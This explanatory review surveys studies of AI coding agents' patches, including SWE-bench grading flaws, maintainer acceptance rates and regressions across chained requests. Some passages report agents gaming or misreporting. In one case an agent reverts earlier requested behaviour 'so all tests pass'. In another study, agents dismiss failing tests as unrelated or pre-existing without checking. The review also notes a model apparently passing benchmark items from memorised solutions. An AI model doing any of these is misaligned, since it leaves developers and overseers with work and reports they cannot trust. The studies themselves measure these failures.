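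The researchers applied the system to 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories. Agents had matching evidence more often than people, by 16 to 18 percentage points on the three questions the model judged but by only 6 points on the question the rule decided.

Agents linked their pull requests to an issue in 29.7 percent of cases, compared with 11.6 percent for people, and included tests more often. When the researchers adjusted for these two features and for size, agents' lead on the rule's question disappeared (−1.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −3.9 to 2.4), but agents still led by about 7 to 11 points on the model's questions. The researchers argue that the model's judgements partly reflect how authors present their work.

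That explanation is plausible but unproven. The model and the rule measured different things, so agents may really have supplied better evidence on the points the model assessed. The model's judgements were also unreliable. When the researchers reran it on the same pull requests, 25 percent of its classifications changed. Its classifications matched the human labels in only 4 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the question, but the two human labelers barely agreed with each other either. The model, Qwen3 32B, was much weaker than the best current models.

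*Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, by Alexopoulos and others (2026), tests the influence of presentation more directly. Yang and colleagues cite its finding that the framing of a change biases models' security reviews. An agent could link its refund function to the original request, describe the calculation clearly and accurately, and truthfully report that all the tests pass. This would make the change look well checked, even though the test expects a refund of 90.

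## Agent patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it does what was requested without breaking anything else. The agent's refund function, submitted with a test that checks for a result of 90, is plausible but not correct. In 2015, before coding agents, Matias Martinez and colleagues checked 84 plausible patches that repair tools had written for Java programs and found only 11 correct ones.

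Researchers can use benchmarks to estimate how often agent patches that pass the tests are still wrong, because many agents attempt the same tasks and each task includes a developer's solution for comparison.

### How benchmarks grade a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests that will judge it. There are two groups of tests:

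- Some tests must start passing. They fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed.
- Other tests must keep passing. They pass both before and after the developer's fix, so a failure suggests that the agent broke something.

A patch counts as resolving the issue only if it passes both groups of tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, passing the first group means the patch solves the issue, and passing the second means it hasn't broken unrelated code. The tests can't fully support either conclusion. They come from the pull request that fixed the issue, and its author wrote them to check one particular solution, not to rule out every wrong one.

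Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. Experts reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

### Comparing an agent's patch with the developer's

PatchDiff, a 2025 tool presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, looks for inputs on which two patches behave differently. Its developers applied it to 877 plausible patches by three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands, which had each resolved 53 to 62 percent of SWE-bench Verified.

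The benchmark ran only the test files that the developer's pull request had changed. The researchers began by running all of each project's existing test files, and found that 7.8 percent of the plausible patches failed a test that the developer's patch passed. A project that runs its whole test suite would have caught these patches.

PatchDiff then searched for further differences in four steps:

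1. It selected functions to test, based on the code that the patches changed.
2. GPT-4o mini wrote tests intended to pass under one patch and fail under the other.
3. PatchDiff discarded tests that also called other parts of the program directly.
4. It ran each remaining test 20 times under each patch, and kept it if it passed every time under one patch and failed at least once under the other.

It found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6 percent. Running all the developers' tests would not have exposed 83 percent of these patches.

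A patch can behave differently from the developer's and still be correct. One issue concerned SymPy, a mathematics library that can turn expressions into Python code. In Python, a tuple (a fixed list of values) with one element needs a comma after that element, and SymPy left it out. The developer's patch added a comma to every tuple, so an empty tuple became "(,)", which is not valid Python. The agent's patch avoided this error by adding a comma only to tuples with one element.

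To find out how many differences were mistakes, the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly incorrect | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

They were uncertain about two thirds of the patches because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in question. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures because each contained a canvas object that Python couldn't store. The agent's patch left the canvas empty when the figure was reloaded, while the developer's patch kept it accessible. The person who reported the issue had asked only for the error to go away.

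If 28.6 percent of all 260 patches were incorrect, as in the sample of 77, then about 11 percent of the plausible patches were wrong, including the 23 that only the developers' full test suites exposed. The agents' average score would then fall by 6.4 percentage points, from 58.5 to about 52 percent. This estimate is probably too low because it treats every uncertain patch as correct, but the small sample also gives the 28.6 percent a margin of error of about nine points either way.

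### Patches that change too much

The researchers also sorted the same 77 patches by how they differed from the developer's:

| Difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches made the same change in different ways | 36 |
| The agent's patch made an extra change | 21 |
| The two patches had no change in common | 16 |
| The agent's patch left out a change | 4 |

Extra changes were five times as common as omissions. Most handled additional situations, such as unusual inputs, which can make a program more robust. But faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 certainly incorrect patches.

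One of these incorrect patches was for the web framework Django. The original code removed an entry called "to" from a dictionary without checking that the entry existed. The agent's patch fixed the bug by removing the entry only if it existed, but also repeated a neighbouring line that added an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. The patch still passed the benchmark's tests.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. For example, SymPy should reject points with imaginary coordinates, but with one setting it also rejected valid points. The agent's patch removed the error for that setting, so SymPy accepted imaginary coordinates too. Another six patches were partial fixes. One corrected how a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn handled fractional values but missed other code with the same bug, so some valid fractions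 still caused an error.

### Writing stronger tests

*SWE-ABS* also studied SWE-bench Verified, but started from the tests instead of the patches. GPT-5 first wrote more tests for each problem and loosened any that depended on details of the developer's patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. It then added tests for related lines of code that no test had run.

The second stage used a form of mutation testing. GPT-5 wrote altered versions of the developer's patch that still passed the original tests, and three models voted on whether each version was equivalent to the developer's. GPT-5 then added tests to reject wrong versions that passed the new tests, and relaxed any tests that correct versions failed. Adding coverage raised the number of problems where the tests rejected a previously accepted patch only from 190 to 198 out of 500, while the mutation stage raised it to 251.

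The final tests rejected 19.8 percent (2,184 of 11,041) of the plausible patches by the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. UTBoost, an earlier system for adding tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches researchers find depends heavily on how well they search.

One issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developer's patch converted the password to text first. The original tests used only a text password, so they accepted 25 patches that lack the conversion and fail if the password is a number. Few users would notice, because most passwords are already text. The 19.8 percent includes such minor faults along with serious ones. It also counts the same mistake once for every agent that made it, so the 2,184 errors are not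 all independent.

New tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 problems and found 53 where the new tests still required details specific to the developer's patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the final figures. On the other 447 problems, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent. That is closer to PatchDiff's estimate of 11 percent, which came from different agents and counted only patches that were certainly incorrect.

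The researchers classified 100 rejected patches by hand. Just under half had faulty logic, and about a third were incomplete fixes. Simple slips such as off-by-one errors were rare.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Benchmark tests also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the problems.

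In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue was a request for Pylint, a code checker, to use Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which did not appear in the issue, so a working patch failed unless its author chose the same name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. The description of one SymPy problem covered a single bug, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

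The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. It corresponds to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

A model can pass an unfair test if it memorized the developer's solution during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required and Django introduced in a later version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks.

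OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, mostly because the tests are too strict or check too little, or because the descriptions are incomplete or misleading. Human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks. *SWE-ABS* found weak tests far more often. Its new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97 of the 150 tasks it sampled from the same benchmark. The two figures measure different things, since a task's tests can accept an occasional wrong patch and the task can still be good enough for comparing models.

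The two kinds of error can cancel out in a benchmark score. If $c$ is the share of patches that are correct, $a$ the share of correct patches that the tests accept and $b$ the share of wrong patches that they accept, then

$$\text{score} = c\,a + (1 - c)\,b.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests reject 10 of the correct ones and accept 10 of the wrong ones. The score is 60 percent, which matches the true share of correct patches, but the tests have misjudged 20 patches. A project that merged the 60 accepted patches would merge 10 wrong ones.

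### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers can also judge a plausible patch. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

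The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told who had written them, and either accepted them or requested changes. They could not run the usual automated checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68 percent of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

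$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's patches accepted}}{0.68}.$$

If the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would therefore be 50 percent. Patches that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected. The adjusted rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the unadjusted rate 34.9 points below. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

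The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could easily be ten points higher or lower than 68 percent, and the study's reported margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The human patches had already been reviewed and revised, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do.

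The maintainers rejected patches for different reasons, so the figure isn't a rate of faulty patches either. Some patches failed to solve the issue or contained bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed and still had a basic functional problem. With Claude Opus 4, many of the failures shifted to code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models in this respect.

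Style probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When the researchers counted every patch rated above 80 percent as a success, the results were very similar.

### Testing what reviewers ask for

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned reviewers' requests into tests in *SWE-Gate*, so that no one has to judge each patch by hand. They collected real code-review requests, such as keeping an interface compatible with existing programs, and used a language model to build 303 repair tasks around similar requirements in 75 Python projects. Each task has a deliberately introduced bug, a functional test that detects it and a separate test for the extra requirement.

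In one task, the data library pandas silently accepts a type of number that it can't write to a certain file format, and the agent has to make it raise an error instead. The error message must also name the unsupported type. A patch that raises an error with a vaguer message passes the functional test but fails the one that checks the message.

The agents attempted every task twice, once with a written statement of the extra requirement and once without it:

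| Model | Passed the functional test, requirement stated | Of those, violated the requirement | Violated it when it was not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 53.6% | 79.2% |

The third column matters more, because an agent can't always guess an unstated requirement. Even when the requirement was stated, the agents violated it in 221 of the 644 patches that passed the functional test, or 34 percent. These patches are incorrect because the requirement was part of the request.

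Stating the requirement reduced violations for every model, but it also lowered success on the functional tests, slightly for GPT-5.5 and by 3 to 10 points for the other models. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement made the repairs harder, though each model attempted each version of a task only once.

The researchers kept a requirement only if a natural, working repair could violate it. This makes violations more likely than in an average task, so a third is not an estimate for everyday work.

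### FrontierCode's blocking criteria

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks and grading criteria come from open-source maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. They can cover correctness, speed, or whether the patch changes unrelated files. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

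The benchmark checks that the agent's own tests fail on the old code. This check would not catch a refund test that wrongly expects 90, since that test fails before the function exists and passes afterwards. The benchmark therefore also runs tests written by the maintainers.

A blocking criterion can concern design alone. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but the warnings could break if somebody later changed where the function prints. The maintainer considered this a reason not to merge.

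Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blocking criteria. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. Kimi K3 scored 17.7 percent. These scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. At least 45.5 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's patches must therefore have met all the blocking criteria. Patches that failed any of them scored zero, but some of those may have had only a design problem.

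Some of the new criteria cover thoroughness. For example, a request might describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the first part has followed the request literally, and its patch would pass a test based on the reported example. Cognition expects a good agent to find and fix the bug in both places.

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. It keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training but also for outsiders to check the criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version gave a run zero if the agent had looked up the solution online.

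### Security, speed and simultaneous requests

A functional test usually checks whether a program returns the expected output for a particular input. Some important properties can't be expressed as an input and an expected output, so a patch can pass every functional test and still lack them.

Security is largely about what must never happen, whatever an attacker enters. Suppose the shop's refund page takes an order number from the customer and inserts it directly into a database command. A test with an ordinary order number passes, but an attacker could enter text that the database treats as part of the command, and so read or change other customers' orders. The page might also fail to check that the order belongs to the person requesting the refund. A test in which customers request refunds for their own orders wouldn't reveal this.

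Comparing a patch with the developer's can miss a flaw that both share. While Cognition was preparing the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark, an agent it used to audit the tasks found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. The benchmark's reference solution now differs from the project's own in 80 percent of the tasks.

Speed is hard to test because slow code can return the right answer. Suppose an agent writes code for a monthly report that finds each refund's order by searching the whole list of orders. With $n$ refunds and $n$ orders, this takes up to $n^2$ comparisons. A test with 10 of each needs at most 100 and finishes at once, but a shop with 100,000 of each could need 10 billion. A time limit in the test would help only if the test used a realistic amount of data. Time limits also cause false alarms, because the same code can run more slowly when the test server is busy.

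Concurrency faults occur when operations overlap in time. Suppose a customer clicks the refund button twice, and two servers handle the requests:

1. The first server checks whether the shop has already refunded the order, and finds that it hasn't.
2. The second server makes the same check before the first has recorded anything, and gets the same answer.
3. Both servers pay the refund.

A test that sends one request after the other passes, because the first refund is on record by the time the second request arrives. Even a test that sends both together will pass unless the timing happens to be unlucky. If the fault appears in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all pass is

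$$(1 - p)^n.$$

If a generated test triggers a fault in only 1 percent of runs, PatchDiff's 20 repetitions would miss the fault about 82 percent of the time.

The results of He and colleagues give some indication of how agents handle related requirements. The table shows how often two of the models passed the functional test, and how often they passed both that test and the one for the stated requirement:

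| Requirement | GPT-5.5: functional | GPT-5.5: both | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: functional | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, escaping and quoting text | 81.1% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 44.6% |
| Performance or code structure | 75.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% | 56.1% |
| Avoiding duplicate processing | 60.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Releasing files and other resources | 84.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% | 42.1% |

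In every row, a large share of the working patches failed to meet the other requirement. The first row is relevant to security because customer text that isn't escaped properly can act as a command. But many escaping mistakes only garble the output, so the row doesn't measure how often agents create vulnerabilities. The second row combines speed with code structure and includes no running times.

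The row on duplicate processing is the closest match to the double refund. However, a function can ignore a request it has already completed and still pay twice when two requests overlap. None of the benchmark's categories covers overlapping operations, and several categories in the table contain only a few dozen tasks.

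## Regressions in agent-written changes, before and after merge

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one request and a codebase that people wrote. In a real project, each change becomes the starting point for the next one, so an unnoticed regression can harm later work as well as the feature it broke.

### How a working change breaks something else

Suppose the shop's refund function is now correct, and a developer asks an agent to make it accept the fee as a fraction (0.1) instead of a percentage (10). The agent changes the function and the web page that calls it, but misses a nightly job that also calls it. The job still passes 10, so for a payment of 10,000 cents the function computes 10,000 × (1 − 10) and returns −90,000. A type checker can accept this because 10 and 0.1 are both numbers.

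Duplicated logic is harder to find because searching for calls to a function won't turn up copies of its code. The email that confirms a cancellation, for example, might contain its own copy of the refund formula. If the shop changes how it calculates refunds and the agent edits only the refund function, the email states one amount and the customer receives another.

An agent can also undo a decision it doesn't know about. Agents often start each task in a new conversation, so they know only the earlier decisions recorded in the repository. Suppose the shop decided to round refunds down, and an earlier agent implemented this without adding a comment or a test. A later agent that tidies the function might round to the nearest cent instead, which would turn a refund of 895 cents into 896.

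In each of these cases, the agent's own tests can pass because they cover only what it was working on. The existing tests catch the regression only if they happen to check the nightly job, the email or the rounding.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta, who also ran the experiment with ten models as reviewers, built their BOBA benchmark to measure what happens when nobody checks an agent's work between requests. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for a change in behaviour that the developers once made. Language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and other models checked that the two matched. Each chain runs as follows:

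1. The agent receives one request in a new conversation, along with the code that the previous request left behind.
2. It edits the code, runs any tests it likes and submits.
3. Hidden tests check the new behaviour, the behaviour from all earlier requests and what the project could do at the start.
4. The next request follows whatever the result. The agent doesn't learn the result or that it is working on a chain.

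Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, the final code passed all the hidden tests in 51 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 66.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39.2 percent. In just under 40 percent of attempts, the agent completed the chain without failing a request or breaking a working test. Depending on the model, 23 to 43 percent of attempts contained at least one regression.

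Much of this is simple arithmetic. The models complete about 95 percent of requests taken one at a time. Even if a mistake had no effect on later requests, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

The chain scores therefore don't show that agents get worse as their own code accumulates. In chains with no earlier failures, the models failed about 2 to 7 percent of requests, depending on the model and the part of the chain. To find out whether a mistake harms later work, Cuadron and Gupta had to compare attempts at the same kind of request on different starting code.

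### Human code, checked agent code and unchecked agent code

The comparison started from code that had passed the hidden tests for every earlier request, written either by the project's developers or by the agent itself. Across eleven models, agents did only about 1 percentage point worse on their own code than on human code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. Correct agent code was therefore almost as good a base for an agent's next change as human code. The comparison doesn't show whether people would find agent code as easy to work with.

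An unnoticed mistake made much more difference. The table shows how often the next request failed its own new tests, leaving out any failures inherited from earlier requests:

| Model | After a request that passed | After an unnoticed failure | The same later requests, on human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

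The last column is needed because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, which explains about 9 points of the increase for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The difference between the last two columns is a better estimate of the harm from building on broken code: 9, 15 and 19 points for the three models. For Claude Fable 5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 20 points, so there may be no harm.

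The attempts on human code also started a new conversation, while the attempts after a failure continued the old one. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because starting a new conversation on the same broken code did not help any of the three models that Cuadron and Gupta tried it with.

### Why requests failed

The models' first attempts at the chains contained 4,787 failed requests. GPT-5.6 assigned each one a cause based on the request, the agent's changes and the test results. The table separates the first failure in each chain, when everything before it still worked, from later failures.

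| Cause, as labelled by GPT-5.6 | First failures | Later failures |
|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 44.0% | 19.3% |
| Left out part of the request | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Wrong logic | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| New code not connected to the rest | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Possible fault in the benchmark | 24.3% | 38.0% |
| No label | 1.6% | 3.6% |

Regressions were the most common cause of first failures but caused fewer than half of them. The test results, which don't depend on a model's judgement, give almost the same figure. In 44 percent of first failures, the change broke something that had worked, and in the other 56 percent only the tests for the new request failed. In 38.5 percent of first failures, all the new tests passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a project that tested only the new feature would have accepted those changes.

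The finer labels are less reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 re-examined 1,733 doubtful cases by running the code, and classified 795 of them as cases where the hidden test was stricter than the request or contradicted it. Those 795 are a sixth of all the failures, so some failures are probably not the agents' fault, although another model or attempt had passed nearly all of the doubtful requests. No person checked the labels. In an earlier version of the experiment, two models assigned the same cause to a failure only 55 percent of the time.

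In 85 percent of chains whose first failure was a regression, the agent broke behaviour it had implemented for an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests before.

### Two decisions that agents undid

One regression happened in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for a way to turn functions into commands with decorators, which are markers written above a function. A decorator for an argument or option had to create a command even when used alone, and GPT-5.6 implemented this correctly.

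Request 9 asked for several markers to work together on one function and didn't mention using one alone. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It saw that the markers came from the latest commit and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then changed the code so that an argument or option marker used alone no longer created a command. The new hidden test and all 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain. Five of the ten models completed request 9 on their first attempt without this mistake.

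In another project, lkml, two stale tests caused the regression. An earlier request had specified an output format without a colon, but the tests still required one. Claude Fable 5 saw them fail while working on something else. It ran them on the code it had received and correctly found that they had already been failing. It then put the colon back "so all tests pass", which undid part of the work from two earlier requests.

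Cuadron and Gupta chose these cases because they are clear, so they may not be typical. In both, the agent could not see the tests for the earlier requests. A real project would normally merge such tests along with the feature, and an agent that ran them would have noticed the problem. BOBA therefore measures how often agents break behaviour that no test visible to them covers, and fewer regressions should get through in a well-tested project.

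The agents used a test runner in 97 percent of requests, but a passing run was little evidence that the work was right. Of the submissions made after a passing run, 8.3 percent failed the hidden tests for the new request, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions.

### What one warning changes

Cuadron and Gupta repeated the experiment, this time warning the agent about failures. If a test from the chain was failing after any of the first 19 requests, the agent got one chance to repair the code before the next request. It received the old request again with a message that verification had failed, but no explanation of what was wrong.

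The warning raised average chain completion from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models, and for three of them it was too small to rule out chance. Depending on the model, 8 to 30 percent of newly failing tests passed again after the next request without the warning, compared with 28 to 60 percent with it.

The repairs also raised the share of chains with at least one regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent made them in a new conversation, without access to the one in which it had written the code.

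More specific feedback worked better. In a related experiment with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the bare warning led to a successful repair in about 30 percent of cases, and naming the failing tests raised this to about 46 percent. Repeating the bare warning took about three rounds to reach the same rate. After eight rounds, more than 40 percent of the mistakes remained.

Occasional false alarms did little harm. Of 100 chains, GPT-5.6 completed 44 without warnings and 60 when every warning was correct. It completed 58 when the checker also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 47 when the checker rejected half of them.

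All the correct warnings came from the hidden tests, which a project doesn't have for a new request. Someone trying out the feature could give a similar warning but would miss some of the faults the tests found, so the gain from 51 to 59 percent is probably near the most that a single bare warning per failure can achieve with these models.

### Features that grow in stages

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, found a similar decline over much shorter sequences. They had ten agents build 73 features in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. Each feature had 2 to 10 stages, averaging 3.6, and each stage extended the one before. The agent kept the same conversation throughout, so it could refer back to its earlier work, but it never saw the results of the hidden tests.

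The agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages but completed only 28.5 percent of features. Even Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6 percent of first stages but completed only 49.3 percent of features. After a successful stage, agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 22.6 percent after a failed one. The gap was almost as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. That comparison controls for difficulty but not for the agents' ability, and stronger agents are more likely to pass both stages.

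In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three language models labeled these stages, and a human check confirmed 56 of a sample of 60 labels.

Regressions seem much rarer here than in BOBA. Among runs where every stage passed its own new tests, only 7.3 percent failed the final tests for the complete feature. Among runs where the complete feature worked, 3.3 percent broke behaviour that existed before the feature.

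Most of the difference may come from the length of the sequences. In BOBA, 1,403 of the 55,545 requests in the models' first attempts caused a regression, or about 2.5 percent. If that rate is the same at every step, the chance of at least one regression in $n$ steps is

$$1 - 0.975^{n},$$

which is about 7 percent for three steps, 10 percent for four and 40 percent for twenty. These are close to the results of both studies. The agreement is only rough, because Wang and colleagues left out runs in which the new behaviour failed, and their agents could remember the earlier stages.

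Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run ended in a failure. In 321 of these, the agent said that the failure was unrelated or had existed before, but it had run the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23, which would have shown whether the failure already existed. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45 percent of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

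### The same task on two histories

An agent's later failures could come from earlier code that is broken, or from earlier code that works but is awkward to change. To separate the two, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own (*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*). The study used 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects, and combined five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

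Agents solved the second and third tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own changes. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop on the later tasks.

The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, with agents succeeding in 33.6 percent of cases on the developers' code and 19.6 percent on their own. Part of this gap follows from how success is defined, because an agent whose starting code fails an earlier test has to fix that failure to succeed, even though the task doesn't ask for that. In 68 percent of cases, the agent's own code was already failing an earlier test at the start, and only 1.9 percent of those cases ended with every test passing.

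When the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The agents succeeded in 56.6 percent of those cases on their own code and 54.3 percent on the developers' code. This agrees with the BOBA comparison of human code and checked agent code. In both studies, later agents did worse mostly because of mistakes that nobody had repaired.

A change that passes every earlier test can still cause failures later. In one sequence, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has an "xrange" function. The library's developers had defined the old name once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the code that the task used, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code that used the old name, and 8 of 10 tests failed. However, the developers had written that newer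 code and could rely on their own definition. An agent adding the same code to its own version might have avoided the old name.

### Telling the agent which tests are at risk

Agents could catch the regressions that existing tests detect by running all of those tests before submitting. In a large project this can take too long, so agents often run only the tests near the code they changed. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that works out which tests depend on which files and saves the result as a text file for the agent to search.

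They tried the tool on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model run on their own hardware. Without the tool, the model's patches broke 562 of 9,245 working tests, or 6.1 percent. With it, they broke 155 of 8,536, or 1.8 percent. But the share of patches that broke at least one test was 30.2 percent without the tool and 33.3 percent with it.

The contrast comes mostly from two patches for the astronomy library Astropy, which broke 402 tests between them when the model worked without the tool. With the tool, the model broke 12 tests on one of these issues and submitted no patch for the other. On the remaining 98 issues, its patches broke 160 tests without the tool and 143 with it. The tool may have prevented two very bad patches, but the experiment provides little evidence that it makes ordinary regressions less common.

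When Alonso and colleagues told the model to write tests first but didn't say which existing tests were at risk, the share of broken tests rose to 9.9 percent. The same caution applies to this result, because four patches accounted for 683 of the 799 broken tests.

### Fixes after the merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looks for later pull requests that repaired merged ones in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. A later pull request counted as a possible fix if the dataset labelled it a fix, the project merged it within 30 days, and it edited at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged nearly all of these for whether each repaired the specific earlier change. In a sample, a human checker agreed with 54 of 60 positive judgements.

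| Merged by 28 June 2025 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is small, about 13 additional fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. The data are also old, ending six weeks after the release of Codex.

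The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the change or the type of task. Projects also often merge agents' pull requests within minutes, so some mistakes that a person would have corrected before merging may have needed a separate fix afterwards. Those mistakes still reached the shared code, but they wouldn't mean that agents make more mistakes overall.

A fix may repair a fault in a new feature rather than a regression. Code with no recorded fix may still be faulty, because the method leaves out repairs that came after 30 days, changed only other files or were part of a pull request with another label. It also can't find faults that nobody noticed. If no customer had complained about receiving 90 cents instead of 90 euros, the original refund function would have counted as a change that needed no fix.

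The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6 percent of the verified fixes for agents' pull requests, and people opened 27.4 percent. These figures don't show who found the fault, because a developer may have noticed it and asked the agent to fix it.

Across all repositories, the agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within repositories, however, pull requests with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult changes, which are also more likely to contain mistakes. A pull request that has needed many rounds of work may therefore deserve another look before the merge.

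### Tracing bugs back to their source

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues instead started from bug fixes and looked for the changes that caused the bugs. They used the same matched sets of pull requests as in their comparison of size. They first found commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash". They then used a standard method called SZZ to find the earlier commit that had last edited the lines changed by each fix, and treated that commit as the cause of the bug.

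By this measure, agents did slightly better than people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the period of agent activity in each project into four equal parts. In every part, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's contained a bug-causing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was negligible in size.

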